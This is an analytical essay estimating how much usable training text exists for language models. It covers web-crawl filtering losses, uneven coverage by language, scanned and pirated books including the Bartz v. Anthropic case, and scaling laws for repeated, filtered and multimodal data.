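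The rule's estimate of training tokens is too low by a factor of √(r/20), where r is the number of training tokens per active parameter. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, r is about 670, so the factor is nearly six. If a closed developer had spent 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the same ratio, its model would have been trained on about 75 trillion tokens, rather than the 13 trillion the rule gives.

Reinforcement learning lowers the estimate, because it uses compute but little web text. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That would imply 41 trillion tokens if xAI had spent it all on compute-optimal pretraining, and 29 trillion if half had gone to later stages. Without knowing a model's design and how its developer divided the compute, an outsider can't tell whether the closed companies have used less text than DeepSeek or several times as much.

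### From a crawl to a training set

A crawler saves each web page as a file that is mostly code. Villalobos and colleagues note that the full file is 10 to 20 times as large as the plain text in it. Text extraction, which strips out the layout code and scripts, therefore removes 90% to 95% of the bytes before any filtering for quality.

Extraction can also lose useful content. Droste and colleagues explain that standard tools often collapse the spacing in code, even though indentation is part of the program in languages such as Python. NVIDIA reprocessed Common Crawl with an extractor that preserves code and recovered a collection of about 428 billion tokens. It also built a mathematics collection that keeps equations intact. A page can therefore be in a widely used crawl for years without its most useful part reaching any training set.

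The K2 Team's pipeline is one of the better documented. After extracting the text, it identifies each page's language, drops unwanted web addresses, cleans the text line by line, discards poor documents and removes personal information. It then looks for duplicates across 19 sources, including Common Crawl and two other large web crawls. It keeps the copy from the source ranked highest on a fixed list, with Wikipedia near the top and the general crawls at the bottom. This leaves 6.75 trillion tokens in 7.75 billion documents.

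The team then grades each document using three small models. The pipeline sorts each model's score into one of 20 levels, and the highest of the three decides the document's grade. The top two grades hold 1.9 trillion tokens, or 28% of the total. The lowest grade holds a billion documents but only 6.5% of the tokens, because its pages are short, at about 435 tokens each compared with more than 1,000 in the top grade.

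Setting these figures beside Epoch AI's estimate for Common Crawl gives a rough idea of the losses:

| Stage | Tokens left | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, plain text in all languages | About 130 trillion | |
| English pages | About 58 trillion | 45% |
| After cleaning, filtering and removing duplicates | 6.75 trillion | 12% |
| Top two quality grades | 1.9 trillion | 28% |

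The first two rows are estimates, and the second assumes that English pages are about as long as others. The third row treats the K2 collection as English because the team takes most of its multilingual text from separate sources. That collection also includes text from outside Common Crawl, so the actual share that remains after cleaning is probably a little below 12%.

Villalobos and colleagues cite experiments that suggest similar losses. In one, standard filtering cut Common Crawl text to 20% of its original size, and the researchers got their best model after discarding half of the remainder, leaving 10% of the original text.

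How much text counts as usable also depends on the quality threshold a developer sets. NVIDIA trains on pages of medium quality and above, whereas the Soofi team left out the medium-quality pages and repeated the good ones. Leaving out medium-quality pages would cut the usable total in the K2 collection from 5.2 trillion tokens to 1.9 trillion. Quality scores can also be wrong. After NVIDIA had begun training Nemotron 3 Nano, it found that adverts and everyday chat were getting high scores among pages it had translated into English. For the public release of that data, it filtered the translated pages again and removed about 10.6% of the tokens.

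### What fraction developers have used

Epoch AI's median estimate is that the indexed web contains 510 trillion tokens of raw text. Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, equal to 7.1% of that estimate, and DeepSeek on 33 trillion, or 6.5%. K2-Horizon was trained on 12 trillion tokens of human text, or 2.4%.

If a fifth of the indexed web's text is good enough to train on, that leaves about 100 trillion distinct tokens. Qwen3's training total is equal to 36% of that amount, DeepSeek's to 33%, and K2-Horizon's human-written text to 12%.

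The two calculations differ fivefold only because the second excludes text that developers would throw away. Models have trained on only a few per cent of the web, but most of the remaining text consists of duplicates, fragments and pages that a filter would reject. The second calculation is therefore a better guide to how much useful text remains, though it also has a wide range. If 10% to 40% of the 510 trillion tokens are usable, DeepSeek's total equals between 16% and 65% of the usable text. These shares are upper limits on how much of the web DeepSeek used, because its total includes code and long documents, and perhaps repeated or synthetic text.

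The amount of text K2-Horizon lost in cleaning suggests that the supply of usable text may be near the lower end of the range. If 12% of the whole indexed web survived the same cleaning, about 60 trillion tokens would remain, and a dataset the size of DeepSeek's would equal more than half of that.

The share is higher again for Common Crawl alone. If a fifth of its 130 trillion tokens survive filtering, as Epoch AI assumes, that leaves 26 trillion, less than the 33 trillion that DeepSeek used. Unless its filters were looser, DeepSeek must have repeated text, added synthetic text or drawn on other sources. Either way, developers who rely on Common Crawl seem to have little good text left to use. By Epoch AI's estimates, three-quarters of the indexed web's text is outside the archive, and developers need their own crawlers to reach it.

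### Uneven coverage by language

These totals are spread unevenly across languages. English accounts for about 45% of Common Crawl's pages. W3Techs, which surveys the technology and languages of websites, gives English a similar share of web content, about 49%, followed by Spanish at 6% and Japanese at 5%. It puts Chinese at only 1.3%, as Stan (2026) reports in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*.

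That last figure is low for a language with so many speakers, and it probably understates how much Chinese text exists. W3Techs counts websites, not words, so a huge forum counts the same as a restaurant's home page. Much Chinese writing is also in apps such as WeChat and Douyin, which, according to Stan, do not share data with outside developers.

In June 2026 China's National Data Administration announced a plan to build validated national datasets for AI training by 2028. It covers manufacturing, energy, health care, finance, agriculture, self-driving vehicles and robots. Most of this would be specialised industrial data, so the plan would do more to open up closed records than to make up for a lack of ordinary Chinese web pages.

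Despite the shortage, the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek have assembled some of the largest training sets disclosed anywhere. The shortage is also not apparent in exam results. Before any later-stage training, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 90.1% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in English, and 90.8% on CMMLU, a Chinese counterpart. But textbook subjects are much the same in every language, so these scores are little evidence of how well the model knows Chinese local affairs or everyday speech.

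The Soofi team ran short of good German text, even though German is comparatively well represented online. It used its best German web pages more than eight times. It also licensed the archives of 916 German newspapers and trade journals, covering 2010 to 2025. The archives contained 193 million articles and 57.6 billion words, but even with repetition they made up only 1.3% of the tokens in the main-stage mixture.

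The team machine-translated English web pages to get more German text. NVIDIA has translated foreign-language pages into English, which can give an English-language model facts that no English page contains. Translating English pages into German gives a model practice in the language, but the content is still what English-speaking writers chose to cover.

The smallest languages have hardly any text to repeat. *MzansiText and MzansiLM* (2026) presents an open collection of text in South African languages, with 2.5 billion training tokens of Afrikaans, 98 million of Sesotho and 6.7 million of Sepedi. It has only about 819,000 tokens of isiNdebele, no more than a handful of novels. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with about 41,000 parameters, while the paper's own small model has 125 million.

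## How much of the world's books models have read

The world's printed books contain roughly 13 to 32 trillion tokens, about as many as one large training set. Developers keep their book lists secret. Outsiders know most about Anthropic's collection, and court records suggest that the company had gathered no more than about a tenth of the world's books.

### Google's count

In August 2010 Google, which was trying to scan every book, announced that the world had 129,864,880 of them. Taycher (2010), in *Books of the world, stand up and be counted!*, explains the count. Google's engineers collected close to a billion catalogue records from more than 150 libraries, national catalogues and commercial suppliers. Removing duplicates within each source left about 600 million records, and grouping those that seemed to describe the same book left 210 million. Excluding recordings, maps and everything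 else that is not printed and bound left 146 million. The engineers then subtracted 16 million bound volumes of periodicals and government documents to reach the final figure.

The total depends heavily on what counts as a book. Google counted every edition of *Hamlet* separately, and the hardcover and paperback of one novel as two books, but it counted pamphlets that a library had bound together as one. Weinberger (2010) assumed that Google was joking about the precision, and argued that any definition of a book would be arbitrary. The count also leaves out sixteen years of new books. It is good enough for a rough estimate, but there are certainly fewer distinct texts than editions.

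### From books to tokens

If a typical book has 80,000 words, or about 100,000 tokens, then 130 million books contain about 13 trillion tokens.

A measured average gives a much higher total. Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2025), in *Institutional Books 1.0*, processed the books that Google had scanned for Harvard Library since 2006. They released the text of 983,004 volumes that they believe to be in the public domain. These contain 242 billion tokens, or about 246,000 each, so

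$$130 \text{ million} \times 246{,}000 \approx 32 \text{ trillion tokens}$$

Harvard's volumes are long, averaging about 390 pages. More than half of their text is in languages other than English, which tokenizers tend to split into more pieces, and scanning errors also break up words. The full collection comes to 248 billion tokens with GPT-4o's tokenizer and 312 billion with Mixtral's. The higher count would raise the world total to 40 trillion. A research library's nineteenth-century volumes are a poor sample of all books, which include paperbacks and picture books, so the true total is probably between 13 and 32 trillion.

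All the world's books would fill between about 40% (low estimate) and nearly all (high estimate) of a training set the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's, which has 33 trillion tokens. Developers who describe their training data report mostly web pages and synthetic text, so their training sets can't also contain every book, contrary to Musk's claim. Adding every book to the roughly 100 trillion distinct tokens of web text worth using would increase the total by 13% to 32%.

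### What libraries have scanned and released

Google said in 2019 that it had scanned more than 40 million books, about 30% of its own count of the world's books. HathiTrust, a digital library that research libraries run together, and the Internet Archive, a nonprofit, also hold millions. Adding their totals to Google's would count some books more than once. HathiTrust, for example, keeps a copy of Google's scans of Harvard's books.

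Most scanned books are not free to use. HathiTrust's records list 91% of Harvard's volumes as public domain, but that is because the collection is old, with at least 60% dating from 1820 to 1920. The share among all books must be far lower, since copyright usually lasts for decades after publication.

Only a few collections offer this material as text ready for training. The largest is Common Corpus, which Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) assembled from public-domain and openly licensed sources. Their paper, *Common Corpus*, also describes the Common Pile, an English-only collection by another group.

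| Collection | Tokens | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional Books | 242 billion | Public-domain volumes from Harvard, 44% English by tokens |
| Common Corpus | 2 trillion | Government, scientific and cultural texts, code and some web text, 48% English |
| Books and newspapers within Common Corpus | 886 billion | Public-domain material, mostly from national libraries and the Internet Archive |
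| Common Pile | 1 trillion | Openly licensed text from varied recent sources, including web pages |

At least 370 billion of the 886 billion tokens come from newspapers. Even if Common Corpus and Institutional Books shared no volumes, together they would contain at most about 760 billion tokens of books, or 2.4% of the 32 trillion.

The share of public-domain books collected is harder to estimate because nobody knows how many exist. If a fifth of the 130 million books in Google's count are out of copyright, which is only a guess, there are 26 million. Harvard's release, smaller sets from the French, Dutch and US national libraries, and about 2 million volumes from the Internet Archive would together cover at most 13% of them.

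Text recognition quality varies. Google's quality score for the Harvard scans averages 88 out of 100, as does the score from a separate tool that checks whether passages look like real language. Neither score measures the percentage of letters read correctly. Cargnelutti and colleagues found the prose generally satisfactory, but tables, graphs and sheet music came out badly. They also trained a small model to sort lines of text by type, and it labelled 13% of lines as noise or broken text. That figure is rough, because the model agreed with its test labels only 71% of the time. The team used the labels to rejoin hyphenated words and remove page numbers in the five most common languages.

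Langlais and colleagues used a language model to correct scanning errors in Common Corpus. On badly damaged pages, the model rewrites the text more than it corrects it, so some of the old text is partly a modern model's guess at the original wording.

Harvard's first release also came with a non-commercial licence. The books are out of copyright, but a company training a commercial model on them would still need an agreement with Harvard or scans from another source.

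### Copyrighted books and the courts

Developers have trained models on copyrighted books as well as those in the public domain. Many used Books3, a collection of copyrighted books that went offline in 2023 after a legal complaint. The fullest account of the books one company gathered comes from *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit by three authors against the maker of the Claude models.

Anthropic downloaded books from the pirate libraries LibGen and PiLiMi. In his June 2025 ruling, Judge William Alsup put the number of pirated copies at over seven million. *This Dutch bookseller thought a request for 3,000 copies* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Anthropic also bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. The company called this Project Panama, and the project's stated aim was to "destructively scan all the books in the world" (Inquisitr, *Used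 booksellers see mass orders for obscure titles as AI training suspected*, 2026).

Alsup ruled that training on lawfully bought books is fair use, an exception in US copyright law that allows use without permission. He did not excuse the pirated library, and Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to settle those claims for $1.5 billion. This was one trial judge's decision, and because of the settlement, no higher court will review it.

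Seven million copies is 5.4% of Google's count. At 100,000 tokens each, they contain 0.7 trillion tokens, about 2% of a training set the size of DeepSeek's. Some of the copies are probably duplicates, and a downloaded book does not necessarily end up in a training set. The bought books would raise the total, but many may be titles Anthropic already had, and even 13 million distinct books would be a tenth of Google's count.

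### The trade in printed books

The ruling gave developers a legal reason to buy paper books, and in 2026 second-hand booksellers noticed a surge in orders. In July, 404 Media's *AI Companies Are Buying Tons of Old Books* reported that ISBNdb, a book-cataloguing company, was offering to buy printed books in bulk for AI developers. *AI companies are buying up old books* (Toohey, 2026) reports that one seller's weekly sales had risen from about 20 books to hundreds since April. ISBNdb then took down the offer and, according to 404 Media, said it had been testing the market and had never bought, scanned or sold a book. Its offer is therefore not evidence that such a supply chain exists.

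The orders are better documented. A bookshop in Galway received an order for 5,000 obscure titles, and booksellers in Berlin got orders worth €10,000 to €50,000, according to The Irish Times' *A ‘bananas’ order for 5,000 obscure titles from a bookshop in Galway* (2026). A dealer in Brooklyn roughly doubled his sales with titles such as *Marriage Litigation in Medieval England*. Bilanz's *Alte Bücher werden in kleine Stücke zerlegt und für KI-Training genutzt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that buyers used names like "Red Sparrow Project" and did not haggle.

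Most buyers stayed anonymous, but Maiberg (2026), in *We Tracked a Shipment of Rare Books*, traced an order of about 1,000 books to an Amazon site in Las Vegas, using a tracking device that a bookseller had hidden in the shipment. Employees say staff at the site cut the bindings off books and scan the pages. Amazon confirmed only that it buys books to "help develop and improve" its products and services. Anthropic says its data programmes do not buy or destroy rare or antiquarian books.

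*Inside the Warehouse Where Amazon Scans and Destroys Books for AI Training* (Maiberg, 2026) gives two reasons why developers would want these books. Much of the text is not online, and anything printed before 2022 is free of AI writing, which can make a model worse if it trains on too much of it. The first reason seems stronger, since developers still have their web crawls from before 2022. In an interview Maiberg published, an Amazon worker described pallets of Japanese books, many books in German and Russian, and library discards. The worker had heard that colleagues scanned the barcodes to weed out duplicates. This suggests that Amazon is looking for text it does not already have.

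Most of the barcodes contain an ISBN, the number that publishers assign to each edition, and some booksellers think developers are working through the list of ISBNs. FlowingData quotes a bookseller who noticed that the very large orders never included rare books without an ISBN. Publishers adopted ISBNs widely only in the early to mid 1970s, and mainly in the West. If developers do buy this way, they will miss many mid-century books, which are too old to have an ISBN and often too recent to be in the public domain. Developers probably don't rely only on ISBNs, though, since the warehouse also received stapled papers presented to the British Parliament.

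### Whether public-domain text has run out

Depue writes that the internet gave AI developers "every book", digitised and freely available. The counts above make this very unlikely. Langlais and colleagues also compared Common Corpus with the thousand largest sources in FineWeb, an open set of web text, and found that less than 2% of the pages overlapped. Training on a web crawl therefore covers little of this material. This is partly because libraries often publish their scans as PDF files, while crawlers mostly collect ordinary web pages, so they may save a document's summary but miss its text.

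Harvard is one of many libraries that worked with Google, and Cargnelutti and colleagues say they are talking to others about releasing more scans. Old newspapers and government documents from Boston's public library were next, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *AI needs more data. Will library stacks be their next frontier?* (2025).

Newspapers may be the largest printed source that training sets have barely used. The US newspapers in Common Corpus total 199 billion tokens and the largest French newspaper set has 111 billion, but the main German set has only 18 billion and the Spanish one 8 billion. These gaps come largely from differences in how much national libraries have scanned and how freely they share it, since German and Spanish newspapers did not publish that much less.

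The imbalance is greater outside Europe. Common Corpus contains 36 billion tokens of Latin but only 2.2 billion of Chinese, 2.7 billion of Arabic and under half a billion of Hindi. Chinese, Arabic and Hindi have long written traditions, so these totals mostly reflect which libraries have opened their collections. The team gathered the corpus's cultural texts only from institutions in Europe and the United States.

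Google's total covers only printed and bound items, so it leaves out the many letters, court rolls, parish registers and account books held in archives. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how many tokens these contain, and developers would have to pay for scanning and handwriting recognition. Public-domain text has not run out, but collecting what remains will cost more than a web crawl.

### What a model gains from old text

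Two small models that Langlais and colleagues trained on Common Corpus provide the closest thing to a test. The larger has 1.2 billion parameters and can be compared with models of similar size that other groups trained mostly on web text. In each of the three tests, a model chooses between two options, so guessing would score about 50%.

| Test | Common Corpus model | Gemma 3 1B | XGLM 1.7B | OLMo 1B |
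|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the grammatical sentence (MultiBLiMP) | 79.7% | 79.9% | 71.0% | 69.9% |
| Choosing the right ending for a story (XStoryCloze) | 52.6% | 59.4% | 56.9% | 51.7% |
| Choosing the likelier cause or effect (XCOPA) | 54.1% | 59.3% | 57.4% | 51.8% |

The model nearly matched Google's Gemma 3 on grammar in many languages. It scored close to chance on questions about stories and everyday cause and effect, but so did OLMo. Training on a lot of formal and historical prose might produce this pattern, since such prose teaches grammar well but describes less of modern daily life. The experiment can't confirm this, because public-domain books and newspapers make up only 44% of Common Corpus, and the models also differ in design and amount of training.

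Harvard's collection includes about 35,000 volumes on medicine, which would teach a model more about the history of medicine than about how to treat a patient today. Old books also contain racist and sexist views. Langlais and colleagues filtered such language out of their public-domain texts, which makes the model safer but removes some of the historical record.

Over 629,000 of Harvard's volumes are longer than 100,000 tokens. Cargnelutti and colleagues suggest that these volumes would help models learn to follow long documents, but they did not train a model to test this.

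The case for adding old books is strongest for languages with little text online. Automatic detection found more than a million tokens in each of 230 languages in Harvard's scans, though it probably mislabeled some of the text. A few million tokens of old books would make no measurable difference to a model's English, but they would be several times the amount of isiNdebele text in the open South African collection.

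## What makes data useful to a model

A few million tokens of scanned books can matter a great deal to a model's isiNdebele and not at all to its English, so a dataset has no fixed worth. Its usefulness is the improvement it brings to a given model, on a given aim, at fixed compute. If L is the loss on a test of that aim after training with compute C, then

$$\text{usefulness of } X = L_C(\text{old data}) - L_C(\text{old data} + X)$$

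Compute has to stay fixed. Otherwise, almost any extra text would look useful simply because the model trained for longer. With compute fixed, the new text replaces some of the old.

Researchers often express the improvement from a change of dataset as a compute multiplier. If a model reaches the same score with half the training compute, the multiplier is two. Its size depends on the test. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) presents a method for choosing pretraining text for a particular goal. Averaged over six benchmarks, the method's multiplier was between 1.27 and 2.42, depending on the method it was compared with. On a test of choosing story endings, it reached 3.7 against random selection.

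Usefulness also depends on what the model already knows, so a short manual on an unfamiliar subject can improve a model more than another copy of a news story it has already learned. In an invented example, a model has trained on 999 copies of one story and gives each correct next token a probability of 0.98. Its loss is about 0.02 per token, so it can learn almost nothing from the thousandth copy. If the next document is instead the first repair manual it has seen for a particular make of tractor, the model might give the correct part number or bolt setting a probability of only 0.05. Its loss there is about 3.0, and it can learn much more from the manual.

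High loss alone does not make text useful, though. Random letters are harder to predict than any manual, but they contain nothing to learn. The manual would also do little for a model whose developer wants only to improve its French grammar.

### Repeating the same text

A pass through the whole dataset is called an epoch. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find out what further epochs are worth. They fitted this formula for the effective amount of data:

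$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)$$

U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of repeats after the first pass. R* is a constant that sets how quickly repeats lose value, and the experiments put it at about 15. For 100 trillion unique tokens seen four times, R is 3, so

$$D' = 100 + 100 \times 15 \times \left(1 - e^{-3/15}\right) \approx 372 \text{ trillion}$$

A model that trains on 100 trillion distinct tokens four times processes 400 trillion tokens and gains about as much as it would from 372 trillion fresh ones. By the formula behind this estimate, the fourth pass is worth 85 trillion fresh tokens and the sixteenth only 38 trillion. No amount of repetition could take the total above 1,600 trillion. Epoch AI relied on results like these when it counted about 100 trillion distinct tokens as an effective stock of 300 trillion.

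There is strong evidence that repeating data a few times works nearly as well as using new data, at least at the scales Muennighoff and colleagues tested. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained four times on 44 billion tokens had a final loss only 0.5% higher than one trained once on 178 billion different tokens.

After too many repeats, however, a model starts to memorise its training text and gets worse at predicting anything else. This is overfitting, and the formula can't represent it, because D' only ever rises. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, count repeated tokens in full but add a penalty:

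$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{\left(U(1+R)\right)^{\beta}} + P\,R\,\frac{N}{U}$$

The last term grows with each repeat and with the number of parameters per unique token, so bigger models overfit sooner. To test a fuller version of this law, the researchers trained the model that each scaling law recommends for 500 million unique tokens and a budget of 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.

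| Scaling law | Recommended parameters | Epochs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 700 million | 10 | 20.4 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 19.3 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.7 |

In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) measured the value of repeated text by comparing models trained on it with models trained on fresh text. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones, on average, after four or five epochs for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs for models trained on 300 tokens per parameter. With a fixed pool of text, the best number of epochs dropped from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion.

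Training on one portion of the text several times before moving to the next gave much worse results than spreading the repeats out.

These measurements suggest that 372 trillion is somewhat too high. In runs of four epochs on a billion unique tokens, a repeated token was worth an average of 0.81 fresh tokens for a 59-million-parameter model, which had about 17 unique tokens per parameter. The average was 0.59 for a billion-parameter model, which had one unique token per parameter. At those rates, 100 trillion tokens seen four times would be worth 343 trillion or 277 trillion fresh tokens.

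In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) are less optimistic about large models. Their fitted law implies that training for four epochs is right only for models of around 3 billion parameters, and that larger ones should use fewer. They also find that repeating data becomes less valuable as the amount of data per parameter rises, while Chai and Xiong find the opposite. Chai and Xiong attribute the disagreement to Qin and colleagues' use of a fitted curve to infer the value of a repeat, because a tiny error in loss then becomes a large error in tokens. That seems plausible, but neither team trained a model with more than a few billion parameters.

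### Getting more from a small dataset

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) examines how low the loss can go with only 200 million tokens but unlimited compute. With standard settings, adding epochs or parameters eventually made the model worse.

Their main remedy was stronger weight decay, a setting that pulls a model's parameters towards zero and so discourages memorising. The best value for their largest models was over 30 times the usual one. With that change, loss kept falling as the models grew, towards a predicted limit of 3.43. The researchers then used ensembling, averaging the predictions of several models trained from different random starts. This lowered the limit to 3.34, and further tuning brought it to 3.27.

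Combining larger models with larger ensembles lowered the limit again, to a loss that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much data to reach. That multiple comes from a fitted curve for the standard method. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), which applies the same measure to model-written documents, gives the curve as

$$L(D) = \frac{1.30}{D^{0.23}} + 1.89$$

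with D in billions of tokens. Going from 0.2 billion tokens to about a billion lowers the predicted loss from 3.77 to 3.18.

Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute, but Kim and colleagues trained a single 300-million-parameter model to imitate eight models of that size and kept 83% of the benefit. They also tried ensembling when training an already pretrained model further on mathematics. An ensemble trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens did better than ordinary training on the full 73 billion.

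Later work supports parts of this. Lovelace and colleagues found that strong weight decay cut their overfitting penalty by about 70%. Yang and Miao (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, found that ensembling delays the point at which more training starts to hurt. In tests with up to 3 billion tokens, *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) improved on Kim and colleagues' recipe by adjusting the batch size (how much text the model processes between updates) and rearranging the text in each epoch.

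The standard method in Kim and colleagues' comparison already repeats its data, so a fivefold gain would come on top of any gain from ordinary repetition. For a developer with 100 trillion good tokens, a fivefold gain would be worth as much as finding 400 trillion more. Kim and colleagues predict from their scaling laws that the gain persists in larger datasets, but 100 trillion tokens is 500,000 times as many as they used in their main test.

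### How much better data has contributed

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han tried to separate the effect of better data from that of better models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one public dataset and one published model recipe, meaning the model's design and training settings. They then trained small models using combinations of the two, such as a 2019 recipe with 2025 data.

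The training data recipes range from GPT-2's to OLMo-2's. The earliest dataset, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. The 2025 datasets include Ultra-FineWeb, which draws on much larger web crawls and uses a trained classifier to pick the pages most likely to improve a model.

Patel and Han compared the models by their scores on OLMES, a collection of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. They couldn't use loss on one fixed text because the models had trained on different datasets. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data since 2019 had cut the compute needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12.0, and six years of better models had cut it by a factor of 3.7.

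The gains from better data and better recipes were largely independent. Separate effects for the dataset and the recipe, added together, explained 88% of the variation in scores, so better data helped old and new recipes by similar amounts.

Most of the twelvefold gain probably came from choosing better pages, not from having more text. At 20 tokens per parameter, 10¹⁹ FLOP is enough to train a 290-million-parameter model on 5.8 billion tokens, which even OpenWebText could supply without repeats. This assumes that Patel and Han trained at roughly that ratio. Because OpenWebText and Ultra-FineWeb are both collections of web text, the result shows the value of selecting from the web but is only weak evidence about data from new domains.

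The largest runs used about one fifty-millionth of the estimated compute for Grok 4. Patel and Han expect data quality to matter less in large models, which have room for both good and bad text. They also point out that much research on model design made large training runs possible, a benefit that doesn't show up in a comparison of small runs.

The tests are also a limitation, because ten easy benchmarks give noisy results and don't cover long programming jobs or professional work. People who build web datasets often choose their filters by training small models and checking scores on similar tests, so part of the gain may come from choosing data that suits the benchmarks. Patel and Han measured only pretraining and did not test whether synthetic data can extend a dataset.

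### Whether filtering still pays with more compute

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested whether large models need less data filtering. They took a random 670 million tokens of Common Crawl and made five filtered versions, the strictest keeping 2.1% of the text. Then they trained models of several sizes on each version, for as many epochs as gave the best result.

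The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better on most of the five filtered versions than on the unfiltered text, however long it trained. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better on the unfiltered text than on any filtered version. The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, so models trained on that version had to repeat them many times. But the unfiltered text also gave better results than much looser filters, including one that kept half of it.

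Even adding web pages with their words in random order improved a large model, one with 330 million parameters. Mohri and colleagues suggest that this is because related words such as "France" and "Paris" still appear together on a scrambled page. The researchers expect false statements that look like good text to do harm, but found few of them. In a check of four exam subjects, pages supporting the correct answer outnumbered pages contradicting it by more than ten to one.

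With a larger pool of text, it takes much more compute for unfiltered data to outperform filtered data. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on an unfiltered Common Crawl archive of 240 trillion tokens would start to outperform training on data from a standard filter at around 10³⁰ FLOP. That is about 2,000 times the estimate for Grok 4 and ten times the 2030 forecast they cite.

Filtering therefore still makes sense for today's developers, and the estimate that only a fraction of the web is worth training on is reasonable for now. However, a developer with far more compute could get some benefit from the rejected pages. The survey *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026) describes a similar pattern, in which models gain more from easy examples when compute is limited and more from difficult or varied ones when it is plentiful.

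### When one kind of data helps with another

Transfer occurs when training on one kind of data improves a model's performance on another. Computer code is the best-known case. Muennighoff and colleagues replaced part of an 84-billion-token English dataset with Python code. Code could make up as much as half of the dataset without lowering the average score on 19 language tasks, but scores fell quickly beyond that. Scores on two tasks rose as soon as they added any code. One of these tasks tests reasoning, and the researchers suggest that models learn from code to keep track of how things change over a long passage.

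On average, then, code was about as good for a model's English as more English, so it is a useful substitute where English text is scarce. But the average can hide losses. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compared mixtures with 25%, 35% and 45% code. In billion-parameter models, a larger share of code was associated with lower scores on two tests of everyday physical situations (correlations of −0.94 and −0.77) and higher scores on a test of social reasoning (0.51). These correlations measure how consistently the scores changed with the share of code, not how much. The physical scores may have been lower because programs seldom describe the physical world. Mathematics seems to help with code, since removing it from the training data in *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (2026) slowed improvement on a programming test.

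Images and sound are more different from text than code is. Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, trained models on seven kinds of data, including speech, images, code and molecules written as strings of symbols. For two kinds i and j in equal amounts, they fitted

$$L = \frac{L(N,D_i) + L(N,D_j)}{2} - C_{ij} + \frac{A_{ij}}{N^{\alpha_{ij}}} + \frac{B_{ij}}{\left(|D_i|+|D_j|\right)^{\beta_{ij}}}$$

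The first term is the average loss of two models trained separately. C is the largest reduction in loss that can come from what the two kinds of data have in common. The last two terms are the loss added because both kinds of data compete for one model's parameters and training. This added loss shrinks as the model and its dataset grow, so combining two kinds of data can improve a large model even if it worsens a small one.

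For speech and text, the formula predicted that a joint model would start to beat separate models at about 28 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens. The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter model on slightly more data than that, and it beat the separate models. But they averaged the results over speech and text, so this doesn't show that speech made the model better at text.

Later experiments in *Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2026) looked at text separately. The researchers trained one model on 520 billion tokens of text and others on the same text plus 520 billion tokens of images or video. Adding video made the model very slightly better at predicting web text, while adding images with captions made it worse. The researchers suspect the captions were the cause, because they read so differently from ordinary writing. On a second collection of text, every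 mixture did worse than text alone. The mixed models also trained on twice as many tokens, so the visual data would have looked even less useful at fixed compute.

*More Than Seeing* (2026) reports a similar result from blanking out the images in a model's training data. Average scores on 15 text benchmarks hardly changed, although the model trained with the images did somewhat better at coding and common sense.

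Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, ran 268 experiments and found that images and text interfered with each other. Images also interfered strongly with learning from audio, but adding audio had almost no effect on learning from images or text. Repeating images or audio more than about twice brought little benefit, so developers can't reuse a small collection of recordings as many times as they can reuse text.

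On this evidence, pictures and sound are a poor replacement for missing text and are useful mainly for abilities that involve them. In Tong and colleagues' experiments, for instance, image-text pairs were essential for answering questions about pictures.

### Whether the next dataset is worth less or more

Under the scaling laws, each addition to a dataset helps less than the one before, even if all the text is equally good. Developers also tend to use their best text first, so the next trillion tokens are likely to be worse than the last.

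Depue argues the opposite, using "O-ring logic", an idea from economics named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. If a product needs every part to work, improving one part is worth more when the others are already good. A dataset that improves a model by 1% might not be worth its cost at first, but could easily be worth it if it takes the model from doing 99% of a job to doing all of it.

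Suppose a job has ten steps, the model succeeds at each one 90% of the time, and a single failure ruins the result. The model then completes the whole job 35% of the time. New data that makes one step perfect raises this success rate to 39%. If the other nine steps were already perfect, the same data would raise the rate from 90% to 100%, more than twice the gain.

The two views are compatible, because one is about loss and the other is about the value of finished work. A dataset can lower the loss by a tiny amount and still remove the last obstacle to automating a job. But Depue's argument is weaker where a person can easily handle the steps the model can't, since most of the value is then available without the last dataset. It also depends on models failing at those steps because they lack data on them. If the failures are careless mistakes over long tasks, niche records won't fix them.

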